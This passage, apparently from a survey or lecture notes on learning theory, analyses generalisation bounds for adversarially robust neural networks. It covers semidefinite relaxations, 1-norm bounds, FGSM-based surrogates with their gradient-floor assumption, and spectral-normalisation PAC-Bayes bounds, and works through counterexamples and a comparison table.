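A tighter certificate would reduce the first term of the theorem, but it would complicate the proof. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later introduced a relaxation that works for any number of layers. It represents a ReLU with input $u$ and output $z$ by the conditions $z\ge0$, $z\ge u$ and $z(z-u)=0$, and relaxes these together with the limits on the input. They report that it often gives substantially tighter bounds. In the one-input example it recovers the true margin of 0.45. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial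 Examples*, studied a least-squares version of the attack problem and proved that this later relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, though usually conservative for several. However, the certificate from this relaxation varies with the input, so it cannot be factored out of the Rademacher sum, and the proof of Theorem 8 does not apply.

### The 1-norm limit and the √d lower bound

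Yin and colleagues emphasise that Theorem 8 has no explicit dependence on dimension when the first layer has a bounded 1-norm. The theorem does contain the dimension-dependent factor $\log(2d_{\max})$, but this grows very slowly. They define the 1-norm of a matrix as the sum of the absolute values of all its entries, so $b_1$ can depend heavily on both the width of the hidden layer and the number of inputs.

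If a first layer has 500 units and 784 inputs, and its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance $1/784$, its spectral norm is about 1.8, but the absolute values of its 392,000 entries sum to about 11,000. With $b_2=1$, $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=60{,}000$, the adversary's term is about 18. Doubling the number of units doubles $b_1$, whereas Khim and Loh's adversarial term depends on the largest row of the first layer rather than the sum over rows.

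Theorem 6 concerns networks of any depth of at least two layers, and limits only the product of their spectral norms. If this product is at most $\Lambda$, then for some universal constant $c>0$ the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ of attacked margins satisfies

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge c\,\Lambda\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}n+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big).$$

The proof uses linear classifiers contained in the network class. Two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-w\cdot x)$, whose difference is $w\cdot x$, and further layers can pass the two values on unchanged. The first and last matrices have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$ and $\sqrt2$, so the network class contains every linear classifier with $\|w\|_2\le\Lambda/2$. A class is at least as complex as any of its subsets, so the $\sqrt d$ factor in the lower bound for linear classifiers with a Euclidean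 limit also applies to the network class.

Yin and colleagues contrast this with the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for ordinary complexity, which depends only logarithmically on dimension. That bound also assumes limits on the row norms of each layer, so it covers a smaller class than Theorem 6. The comparison is still fair, because the networks in the proof have only two units per hidden layer and also satisfy moderate limits on their row norms.

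Theorems 6 and 8 are compatible because a limit on $b_1$ excludes the networks that produce the factor $\sqrt d$. Suppose every entry of $w$ is $1/\sqrt d$. Then $w$ has Euclidean norm 1 in any dimension, but the absolute entries of the first-layer matrix with rows $w$ and $-w$ sum to $2\sqrt d$. If $b_1$ is large enough to include this network, the adversary's term in Theorem 8 also grows like $\sqrt d$. The class eventually excludes this network if $b_1$ stays fixed while $d$ grows.

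The adversary's term also has a bound that doesn't involve $b_1$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice gives $\hat G(v_k,W_1)\le\sqrt d\,s_1s_2$, so $\min\{b_1b_2,\sqrt d\,s_1s_2\}$ can replace the product $b_1b_2$ in that term. With spectral limits alone, the surrogate's adversarial term therefore grows at the rate in Theorem 6. For the Gaussian layer with $s_2=1$, the term falls from about 18 to 0.08, even though the new bound has an explicit factor of $\sqrt d$.

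This weakens the case for choosing a 1-norm limit on the basis of Theorem 8. Such a limit helps when each hidden unit relies on a few inputs and there are not too many units. For a wide, dense layer, the spectral limit can give a much smaller adversarial term. (The quantity $A$ needs less than $b_1$ as well, since the argument behind it uses only the sum of the Euclidean norms of the rows, which is about 500 in this example.)

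### The neural-network experiment

Yin and colleagues tested whether penalising the 1-norm of the weights narrows the robust generalisation gap on MNIST. They trained a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the whole training set, minimising the cross-entropy loss on adversarial examples plus $\lambda$ times the 1-norm. They used PGD to generate the adversarial examples for training and to measure robust accuracy on training and test images. The experiment did not use the semidefinite surrogate, which cannot handle a network this deep.

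Conference slides by Yin and colleagues show the results for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.008. The gap between robust training and test accuracy shrinks as $\lambda$ increases. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.05, so the gaps are at most about five percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network that motivated the paper had a gap of 49 points.

The result is consistent with the general advice to control the 1-norm, but it does not test Theorem 8. The experiment did not compare the 1-norm penalty with others, such as a spectral-norm penalty, so regularisation in general could have narrowed the gap. As in the linear experiment, a narrower gap does not imply higher robust test accuracy.

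## Gao and Wang: replacing the worst case by a one-step attack

The tree transform and the semidefinite relaxation never underestimate the harm an attack can do, but they often overestimate it. Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, instead replaced the worst perturbation with one produced by a real attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the loss gradient. Xiao and colleagues call the resulting loss a more meaningful surrogate than the earlier ones, but object to an assumption required for Gao and Wang's proof.

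### The FGSM loss

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear near the clean input. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\approx\ell(f(x),y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y).$$

When $p=\infty$, the right-hand side is largest if every coordinate of $\delta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the matching coordinate of the gradient. This gives the attacked input and the FGSM loss:

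$$x^F=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big),\qquad\ell_F(f(x),y)=\ell(f(x^F),y).$$

Computing the FGSM loss takes one backward pass through the network for the gradient and one forward pass for the loss at $x^F$, instead of an inner maximisation. Since $x^F$ is an allowed input, its loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss, so the FGSM loss is a lower surrogate.

For a binary linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss, FGSM finds the worst perturbation. The same is true of a ReLU network if no hidden unit switches on or off within the allowed region, because the network is linear there. FGSM is therefore exact for the eight-hidden-layer network on which the tree transform is very loose, and for the one-input example $\mathrm{relu}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ at $x=1$, where both upper surrogates overestimate the worst-case loss.

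FGSM can fail when the slope changes within the allowed region. Take $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$, with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Clean input | Clean margin | Margin after FGSM | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |

From 0.05, FGSM steps over the minimum at the origin and lands at $-0.05$, where the margin is the same as before. From 0.03, it lands at $-0.07$ and raises the margin, so the FGSM loss is lower than the clean loss. FGSM can also miss a successful attack. If we subtract 0.02 from the output of this network, the input 0.05 has margin 0.03 both before and after FGSM, but an attacker who moves it to the origin gets a margin of $-0.02$ and a wrong label.

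### A bound that depends on rank but not on depth

According to the abstract of Gao's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, the main theorem bounds the complexity under FGSM attacks with $p=\infty$ in terms of the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices. The bound improves on earlier ones in its dependence on width and does not depend on depth. The idea behind the result is that limits on norm and rank place these networks inside a class of shallow networks followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. The abstract contains no formula, so how the bound scales with $\varepsilon$, $n$ and the ranks is unclear from the abstract alone.

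The first layer is enough to show why this helps. Suppose $W_1$ has rank $k$. We can write it as $UV$, where $V$ has $k$ orthonormal rows, so that

$$f(x)=g(Vx),$$

where $g$ is a function of only $k$ numbers and contains all the rest of the network. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most the product of the spectral norms. If we now let $g$ be any function with this Lipschitz constant, the larger class contains the original networks however many layers they have. Its covering number depends on $k$, the Lipschitz constant and the size of the inputs. Golowich and colleagues had used a related reduction for ordinary complexity.

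Two conditions limit what this achieves. The product of the spectral norms must not grow with depth, so Gao and Wang use spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to limit its spectral norm. The rank must also be small, because in a generic count of Lipschitz functions of $k$ variables, with $k$ at least 3, the complexity falls only like $n^{-1/k}$. At $k=10$, halving the complexity takes about a thousand times as much data. A proof that uses more of the network's structure could give a faster rate, so this rate is not necessarily Gao and Wang's.

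Low rank can also explain a weaker dependence on width, because a low-rank matrix has fewer degrees of freedom. A $512\times512$ matrix has 262,144 entries, but about 5,100 numbers are enough to describe one of rank 5.

None of this reduces FGSM's error. Both weight matrices of the network that computes $|x|$ have rank one and spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and FGSM still misses the origin.

Gao and Wang also prove that the complexity under FGSM is at least as large as the complexity without an attack. According to the dissertation's abstract, weight normalisation can limit the adversary's effect. Gao uses "adversarial Rademacher complexity" for the class of FGSM losses, not exact adversarial losses. A review of Gao and Wang's article concludes that learning under FGSM is easier than earlier work had suggested, and that adversarial training is never easier than ordinary training. Both conclusions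 go further than the theorems, because the smaller bound covers only networks of limited rank against one attack, and a larger Rademacher complexity does not imply a larger error for the trained network. The review also reports experiments on synthetic data in which the complexity did not depend on depth when the weight matrices had low rank.

### Why the proof needs a floor on the gradient

The formula for $x^F$ removes the search over perturbations, but $x^F$ still depends on every weight in the network, so peeling fails for the same reason as before. Gao and Wang used covering numbers instead. Zou and Liu (2023) credit this technique as the motivation for their own proof in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*.

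A covering argument has to show that two networks $f$ and $g$ with similar weights have similar losses under attack. Let $x_f$ and $x_g$ be the inputs that the attack produces against them. Then

$$|f(x_f)-g(x_g)|\le|f(x_f)-g(x_f)|+|g(x_f)-g(x_g)|.$$

The difference $|f(x_f)-g(x_f)|$ compares the two networks at the same input, and the usual methods can bound it. The difference $|g(x_f)-g(x_g)|$ is at most the Lipschitz constant of $g$ times the distance between the two attacked inputs. The proof therefore requires the attacked inputs to be close whenever the networks are close.

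The Euclidean version of the attack, which moves the input by $\varepsilon$ along the gradient itself, shows what can go wrong. It divides the gradient by its norm, so when the gradient is tiny, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the step. If two gradients $u$ and $v$ both have norm at least $\kappa$, then

$$\left\|\varepsilon\frac{u}{\|u\|_2}-\varepsilon\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\right\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|u-v\|_2.$$

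This inequality puts $\kappa$ in the denominator of the final bound. As Xiao and colleagues report, Gao and Wang assume that the loss gradient has size at least $\kappa$ at every input in the domain, and their bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ goes to zero. The complexity is at most $1/2$ for losses between 0 and 1, so the divergence comes from the way the proof controls the attack.

The instability is real, however, and the exact adversarial loss does not share it. Consider

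$$f(x)=1+\eta x-10\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.05)$$

at $x=0$, with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If $\eta=0.001$, FGSM moves left, where the margin stays at about 1. If $\eta=-0.001$, it moves right and the margin falls to about 0.5. The worst margin is about 0.5 in both cases. Replacing the maximum with an explicit attack has made the loss jump in response to a change in the weights that barely affects the maximum.

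For the sign attack, a lower bound on the gradient's norm is not enough. The gradients $(1,0.001)$ and $(1,-0.001)$ both have norm above 1 and are only 0.002 apart, yet their perturbations differ by $2\varepsilon$ in the second coordinate. A lower bound of $\kappa$ on the absolute value of every coordinate would work, because a coordinate would then have to change by at least $2\kappa$ to change sign. Xiao and colleagues write the condition as $|\nabla\ell(f(x),y)|\ge\kappa$, which leaves unclear whether it applies to the norm or to each coordinate.

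If the gradient is continuous and every coordinate stays away from zero throughout a connected domain, no coordinate can change sign. The loss then always rises or always falls as a given input coordinate increases, and FGSM is exact. For images, brightening a particular pixel would always be evidence for a given label or always be evidence against it, regardless of the other pixels.

A floor on the norm is less restrictive but does not make the attack exact. The slope of $|x|$ has size 1 everywhere except at the origin, and FGSM still misses the worst case. The corner at the origin is not essential to this failure. Let ELU be the smooth activation that equals $u$ for positive $u$ and $e^u-1$ otherwise, and take

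$$f(x)=\mathrm{ELU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ELU}(10x_2)+\mathrm{ELU}(-10x_2).$$

Wherever $x_1$ is positive, the gradient has norm at least 1. At $(1,0.05)$ with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the clean margin is 1.107. FGSM moves to $(0.9,-0.05)$ and lowers the margin to 1.007, but at $(0.9,0)$ it is 0.9. (The Euclidean attack also fails here. It reaches a margin of 1.07, although an input at the same distance has margin 0.91.)

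### The floor at well-fitted points

Training tends to violate the gradient assumption, because it drives the loss on each example towards zero and flattens the loss there. For the binary cross-entropy loss,

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}{1+e^{yf(x)}}.$$

The denominator is 2 at margin 0, about 149 at margin 5, and about 22,000 at margin 10. The ramp and hinge losses are worse in this respect, since their gradients are exactly zero once the margin is large enough.

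A steeper network cannot compensate for a very small loss. Suppose the gradient has Euclidean norm at least $\kappa$ throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a data point. Following the loss downhill for a distance $\varepsilon$ then lowers it by at least $\kappa\varepsilon$. The loss cannot become negative, so it must have been at least $\kappa\varepsilon$ at the data point. If $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss at any data point, it follows that

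$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\ge\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\ell_{\min}}.$$

A single example that the network fits extremely well is therefore enough to make the factor $\varepsilon/\kappa$ huge.

The assumption also restricts the class of networks, because a uniform bound needs one value of $\kappa$ for all of them. A class defined only by upper limits on norms and ranks includes the network whose weights are all zero, and its gradient is zero everywhere. The theorem applies only to classes that exclude such networks.

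### Farnia, Zhang and Tse: bounds for named attacks

Bounds for specific attacks predate Gao and Wang's article. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) uses the PAC-Bayes method to prove margin bounds for three gradient-based attacks. This method bounds the risk of a classifier with random noise in its weights, and the bound carries over to the trained network if the noise hardly changes the margins. Noise in the weights also changes the inputs that the attack produces, so the proof has to control the same instability as the covering argument.

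Their Theorem 2 covers the fast gradient method with $p=2$, the Euclidean attack described above. It concerns networks with $l$ layers of at most $h$ units and inputs of Euclidean norm at most $B$. Write $s_i$ for the spectral norm of layer $i$ and

$$\Pi=\prod_{i=1}^ls_i,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^l\prod_{j=1}^is_j.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate under this attack on new data is at most the fraction of training examples whose attacked margin is $\gamma$ or less, plus a term of order

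$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\Phi+l\log\frac{ln\log M}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}},$$

where

$$\Phi=\Pi^2\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\Pi S\Big)^2\sum_{i=1}^l\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{s_i^2}.$$

The constant $M$ limits how far the spectral norms can be from their geometric mean. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the corresponding bound without an attack. The product $\Pi S$ bounds how quickly the loss gradient can change as the input moves, and the factor $\varepsilon/\kappa$ converts a change in the gradient into a change in the attack.

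The theorem assumes that the activation function, the loss, and their derivatives all have Lipschitz constant 1. The activations ELU and tanh satisfy this, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero. The theorem also assumes that the gradient floor holds for every network in the class, every label, and every point within $\varepsilon$ of the set of possible inputs.

If a network has five layers, each with spectral norm 1, then $\Pi=1$ and $S=5$. The loss gradient cannot exceed 1, so $\kappa$ is at most 1. With $\varepsilon=2.44$, the size of the Euclidean attacks in Farnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the factor in brackets is therefore at least 13. If the network fits one image with a loss of 0.000045, the factor exceeds 650,000 by the inequality for well-fitted points.

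Theorem 3 extends the result to the projected gradient method, the multi-step attack behind PGD training. For $N$ steps of size $\alpha$, it replaces $\varepsilon/\kappa$ with

$$\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-(2\alpha\Pi S/\kappa)^N}{1-2\alpha\Pi S/\kappa}.$$

This is a geometric series because each step starts where the previous one ended, so any difference between two attacks can grow with each step. If $2\alpha\Pi S$ is less than $\kappa$, the series stays bounded for any number of steps. Otherwise the bound can grow exponentially with $N$. Farnia and colleagues used 15 steps of size $2\varepsilon/15$, about 0.33. In the five-layer example, the factor in brackets becomes about 35 million even with $\kappa=1$. The theorem covers a stronger attack than FGSM, but its bound is useful only for networks with much smaller spectral norms.

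Their third attack, Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), shows that the trouble with $\kappa$ comes from fixing the size of the step. WRM has no fixed radius and instead maximises

$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\frac\lambda2\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\Pi S$, the penalty makes this problem concave in $\delta$, so gradient ascent can find the unique maximum. The solution satisfies $\delta=\nabla_x\ell(f(x+\delta),y)/\lambda$. This formula does not divide by the norm of the gradient, and the complexity term in Theorem 4 contains $1/(\lambda-\Pi S)$ in place of $\varepsilon/\kappa$. The drawback is that the adversary barely moves inputs where the loss is nearly flat, even if a larger perturbation would cause an error.

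Farnia and colleagues checked the assumed lower bound on the gradient norm by plotting the norms at the training images for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They took the distribution after spectral normalisation as a sign that the bound holds. This is weak evidence, because the theorem needs the bound to hold at all nearby inputs and for every network in the class, and the plot covers only the training images.

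Their experiments do support spectral normalisation as a regulariser. On AlexNet, it raised test accuracy under attack by 9 percentage points for the fast gradient method, 11 for the projected gradient method and 4 for WRM. It improved test accuracy in almost all of the 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method they tested, using CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Normalisation also made it much harder for AlexNet to fit random labels, which adversarial training alone had only slightly delayed.

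These results are consistent with the theorems' dependence on spectral norms, but they do not isolate the effect of $\kappa$. Farnia and colleagues report that spectral normalisation tightened their margin bounds by a factor of about $10^5$ for the two fixed-radius attacks, compared with $10^2$ for ordinary training.

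## What each surrogate guarantees, and what it does not

The tree transform and the semidefinite relaxation are upper surrogates for the adversarial loss, and the FGSM loss is a lower surrogate. Xiao and colleagues object that a bound on the complexity of any of these surrogates "cannot bound the robust generalization gap". This is right for the FGSM loss but too strong for the two upper surrogates. The theorems for the upper surrogates bound both the robust population risk and the gap, though their bound on the gap need not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

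### The objection

Bounding the robust generalisation gap with the Rademacher theorem requires the complexity of the class of adversarial losses. Khim and Loh, Yin and colleagues, and Gao and Wang each bound the complexity of a different class. Xiao and colleagues group all three under the label "Change Definition". They describe a surrogate as an approximation to the adversarial loss and do not require either one to be larger.

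In their appendix, they accept more specifically that Khim and Loh's theorem bounds the robust population risk. However, they note that it does not directly describe the gap between training and test performance, and that its training term is the average transformed loss rather than the loss that adversarial training minimises. They make the same two criticisms of the semidefinite surrogate. They also object to Gao and Wang's floor on the gradient and, again, to the change of loss.

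Awasthi and colleagues had remarked more mildly in 2020 that bounds on the two upper surrogates might not lead to meaningful bounds on the adversarial loss. In *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) repeat this remark and criticise each method. They object that the slack of the tree transform grows exponentially with depth, that the semidefinite bound does not extend beyond one hidden layer, and that Gao and Wang assume the learner knows the attack in advance, although a real attacker could use any attack. The second and third criticisms are accurate, but the exponential growth is a worst case, since the tree transform is exact for some deep networks.

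Khim and Loh describe their results as a "sample-based guarantee on the risk of a trained predictor"; they did not set out to bound the gap. Yin and colleagues require the surrogate to be at least as large as the adversarial loss. They add that it should be as close to that loss as possible, because otherwise it would not represent the network's robustness.

### Upper surrogates: a bound on risk, and on the gap up to the slack

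Let $\hat\ell$ be a surrogate with values between 0 and $C$. Write $\hat R(f)$ for its expected value on new data and $\hat R_n(f)$ for its average on the training sample. By the Rademacher bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\hat R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+c_n,\qquad c_n=2\,\mathfrak R_S(\hat\ell_{\mathcal F})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $\hat\ell$ is an upper surrogate, then $\tilde R(f)\le\hat R(f)$, and therefore

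$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+c_n.$$

Khim and Loh's Corollary 2 and Yin and colleagues' Theorem 8 both have this form. To turn it into a bound on the gap, subtract the robust empirical risk from both sides. This step is a derivation from the published theorems, not a result that either paper states. With $\Delta_n(f)=\hat R_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$ for the average slack on the training sample,

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le c_n+\Delta_n(f).$$

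The theorems concern the complexity of the wrong class, but that does not prevent them from bounding the gap. They cannot show that the gap disappears with more data, because $\Delta_n$ need not fall, even though $c_n$ falls roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ for fixed limits on the norms.

A bound on the robust generalisation gap can stay above zero however large the sample, even when the gap itself is 0. Consider the one-input network $\mathrm{relu}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, and suppose every input is $x=1$ with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Training data and new data are identical, so the gap is 0. The adversarial hinge loss is 0.55, while the tree transform gives 0.65 and the semidefinite relaxation gives 0.60. These surrogates exceed the adversarial loss by 0.10 and 0.05 respectively, and their bounds on the gap stay above those amounts at any sample size.

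One should judge an upper surrogate by the sum of its training average and its complexity, because a small complexity term alone does not guarantee a useful bound. For example, the constant 1 is an upper surrogate for any loss between 0 and 1. Its Rademacher complexity is 0 for every class of networks and every adversary. However, its training average is always 1, and the resulting risk bound is valid but exceeds 1.

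The slack $\Delta_n(f)$ also cannot exceed the average surrogate loss on the training data, $\hat R_n(f)$, because the adversarial loss is never negative. If a network's average surrogate loss is 0.02, its average slack is at most 0.02, and the theorem bounds the gap by at most $c_n+0.02$. The objection therefore matters mainly for networks that resist attack but have a large surrogate loss.

For those networks one can measure the slack on the training sample. Run any attack on the training inputs and let $R_n^{\mathrm{att}}(f)$ be the average loss that it finds. An attack never finds more than the adversarial loss, so

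$$\Delta_n(f)\le\hat R_n(f)-R_n^{\mathrm{att}}(f).$$

Both terms on the right are computable. A weak attack makes the estimate looser but never invalid. In the one-input example, a single FGSM step reaches the loss of 0.55, so the estimate for the tree transform equals the exact slack of 0.10. Without an attack, one would subtract the clean loss of 0.50 and get an estimate of 0.15.

Could a better proof remove the slack from the bound on the gap? Let $\Delta(f)=\hat R(f)-\tilde R(f)$ be the expected slack on new data. Then

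$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)=\big(\hat R(f)-\hat R_n(f)\big)-\big(\Delta(f)-\Delta_n(f)\big).$$

The theorems bound only the first bracket. Proving that the whole expression goes to zero would also require showing that, for every network in the class, the average slack on training data, $\Delta_n(f)$, is close to the average slack on new data, $\Delta(f)$. But the slack contains the adversarial loss, so this is essentially the original problem again. An upper surrogate avoids this step because $\Delta(f)$ is never negative and can be dropped, which leaves $\Delta_n(f)$ in the bound.

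The other limitation that Xiao and colleagues name, the mismatch with adversarial training, affects how useful the theorems are but not whether they hold. The inequality also covers a network that PGD adversarial training produced. For such a network, three averages over the training data come in a fixed order:

$$R_n^{\mathrm{PGD}}(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)\le\hat R_n(f).$$

PGD training reduces the loss on the perturbations that PGD finds. This loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the certified upper bound may stay high. Certified training reduces that upper bound, which is the loss that appears in the risk bound.

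A bound on the gap has a difficulty of its own. To get from the gap to the robust population risk, one must add the robust empirical risk, and nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network. PGD gives only a lower estimate. Anyone who wants a guarantee on new data therefore still needs an upper surrogate for the training term, even if the complexity term concerns the exact adversarial loss:

$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

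If fresh labelled data are available, an upper surrogate can certify a single trained network without any complexity term. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\hat R(f)$ is at most the average surrogate loss on $m$ new examples plus $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, with $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this extra term is 0.012. The Rademacher theorems are less practical for certifying such a network, but they give a guarantee from the training sample alone and show which properties of the weights keep the surrogate's own gap small.

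### Lower surrogates: no control over robust risk

For the FGSM loss $\ell_F$, let $R_F(f)$ be the risk under FGSM on new data and $R_{F,n}(f)$ its average on the training sample, and compute $c_n$ from the complexity of the FGSM losses. The Rademacher bound gives

$$R_F(f)\le R_{F,n}(f)+c_n.$$

This limits the damage that FGSM does to new inputs. The robust population risk is at least $R_F(f)$, so the inequality points the wrong way for a guarantee against other attacks. To repair it one has to add the expected slack $D(f)=\tilde R(f)-R_F(f)$. Since $R_{F,n}(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)$, this leads to

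$$\tilde R(f)\le R_{F,n}(f)+c_n+D(f),\qquad\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le c_n+D(f).$$

These two inequalities are again derived from the general theorem, not taken from Gao and Wang. They look like the ones for an upper surrogate, but $D(f)$ is an average over unseen data, whereas $\Delta_n(f)$ is an average over the training sample. We cannot determine $D(f)$ by inspecting the training sample, because a network can behave differently around the points it was trained on than around unseen points.

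In this example, the FGSM losses have no complexity, but the robust generalisation gap is almost 1. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely and all with label $+1$, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. For any set $A$ of these numbers, let $f_A$ be a network whose score is 1 except for a narrow dip just above each $k$ in $A$, which starts at $k+0.03$, reaches $-1$ at $k+0.05$ and ends at $k+0.07$. Three ReLUs are enough for each dip.

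The score is flat at every whole number, so the gradient there is zero, FGSM leaves the input unchanged, and the classifier is correct. Every $f_A$ has the same FGSM loss on every input, so the class of FGSM losses contains one function and its Rademacher complexity is 0. An adversary who searches the allowed region finds the dip and causes an error at each $k$ in $A$. If we draw 1,000 training inputs and $A$ contains all the other numbers, the robust empirical risk is 0 and the robust population risk is at least 0.999, while the risk under FGSM is 0 on both training and new data.

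Gao and Wang's lower bound on the gradient rules out the flat spots, but if it applies only to the norm, a small change makes the example work again. Give each input a second coordinate $x_2$ that equals 0 in all the data, and add $0.5x_2$ to the score. The gradient of the score now has norm at least 0.5 wherever it exists, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is bounded away from zero throughout the allowed regions. FGSM lowers $x_2$ by 0.1, which reduces the score to 0.95 for every $A$, but it still misses every dip. A lower bound on each coordinate of the gradient would rule out the example, but under mild further conditions it would also make FGSM exact. Tight limits on the weights would also prevent a million steep dips, but using those limits would require an argument about the adversarial losses themselves.

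No upper surrogate can produce a small risk bound in this example. Whenever its inequality holds, the training average plus $c_n$ is at least the robust population risk, which is at least 0.999.

Estimating $D(f)$ on test data does not help either. A stronger attack finds errors that FGSM missed, but this estimates $D(f)$ only from below, and the repaired inequality needs an upper bound. Only an upper surrogate can provide one. If the surrogate's expected value is $\hat R(f)$, then $D(f)\le\hat R(f)-R_F(f)$. Adding $R_F(f)$ to both sides gives $R_F(f)+D(f)\le\hat R(f)$, but $\hat R(f)$ was already a bound on the robust risk without FGSM.

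What a lower surrogate can prove is that a network is vulnerable. The Rademacher bound also holds in the other direction, with the same complexity, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\tilde R(f)\ge R_F(f)\ge R_{F,n}(f)-c_n.$$

If FGSM causes errors on 30% of the training inputs and $c_n$ is 0.05, the robust error rate on new data is at least 25%. An upper surrogate cannot give this lower bound, because its loss can be high even when the robust error is zero.

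Xiao and colleagues have some reason to prefer the FGSM loss, since it resembles what adversarial training computes and is closer to the adversarial loss on many inputs. But for a guarantee, whether a surrogate overestimates or underestimates the adversarial loss matters more than the typical size of its error, and by that standard FGSM is the weakest of the three.

### The three approaches side by side

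| | Tree transform | Semidefinite relaxation | FGSM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Upper | Upper | Lower |
| Depth covered | Any, with an explicit factor of about the square root of the depth | One hidden layer | Any, with no explicit factor |
| Attack norm | Any $p$ | $p=\infty$ | $p=\infty$ |
| Main assumptions | Increasing activations with Lipschitz constant 1 that map 0 to 0; monotone loss | ReLU activations; ramp loss | Loss gradient of size at least $\kappa$ everywhere |
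| Norms in the bound | Frobenius norm and largest row $q$-norm of the first layer; largest row 1-norm of each later layer | Spectral norms; sum of absolute entries of the first layer; sum of Euclidean row norms of the second | Spectral norms, together with ranks |
| Width and input dimension | No explicit factor, but the norms can grow with both | Explicit factor is only logarithmic, but the norms can grow with both | Weaker dependence on width than in earlier bounds |
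| Computation | About two forward passes per input | One semidefinite program per class for each network | One gradient and one further forward pass per input |
| What the theorem bounds | Robust population risk | Robust error rate on new data | Risk under FGSM |

Xiao and colleagues list the semidefinite surrogate among methods for multi-layer networks, although its theorem covers only one hidden layer.

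The norms can also hide a bound's dependence on the number of classes $K$. Khim and Loh's multiclass bound contains $K$ as an explicit factor. In Yin and colleagues' Theorem 8, $K$ appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, but the bound also sums the Euclidean norms of the output weights over all classes. If each class has output weights of norm 1, this sum is $K$, and the adversary's term grows in proportion to it. Mustafa and colleagues object that all earlier bounds grow at least as fast as $\sqrt K$, which makes them unsuitable for problems with very many labels.

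### Whether minimising a surrogate finds the most robust classifier

A risk bound applies to whatever network one already has. It does not imply that the network with the lowest surrogate loss is the most robust one available. Compare the one-input network with $0.4\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, at $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The worst-case margins are 0.45 and 0.36, so the one-input network is better under attack. After the tree transform the margins are 0.35 and 0.36, and the order is reversed. (The semidefinite relaxation gives 0.40 and 0.36, which preserves the order.)

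The same difficulty arises earlier, when a continuous loss replaces the 0-1 loss and the worst case is kept exact. A loss is consistent if driving its risk to the minimum over a class also drives the robust error rate to its minimum. Calibration is the corresponding condition at each single input. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers with weights of Euclidean norm 1 under attacks with $p=2$. In this setting, the robust 0-1 loss is 1 exactly when the clean margin is at most $\varepsilon$.

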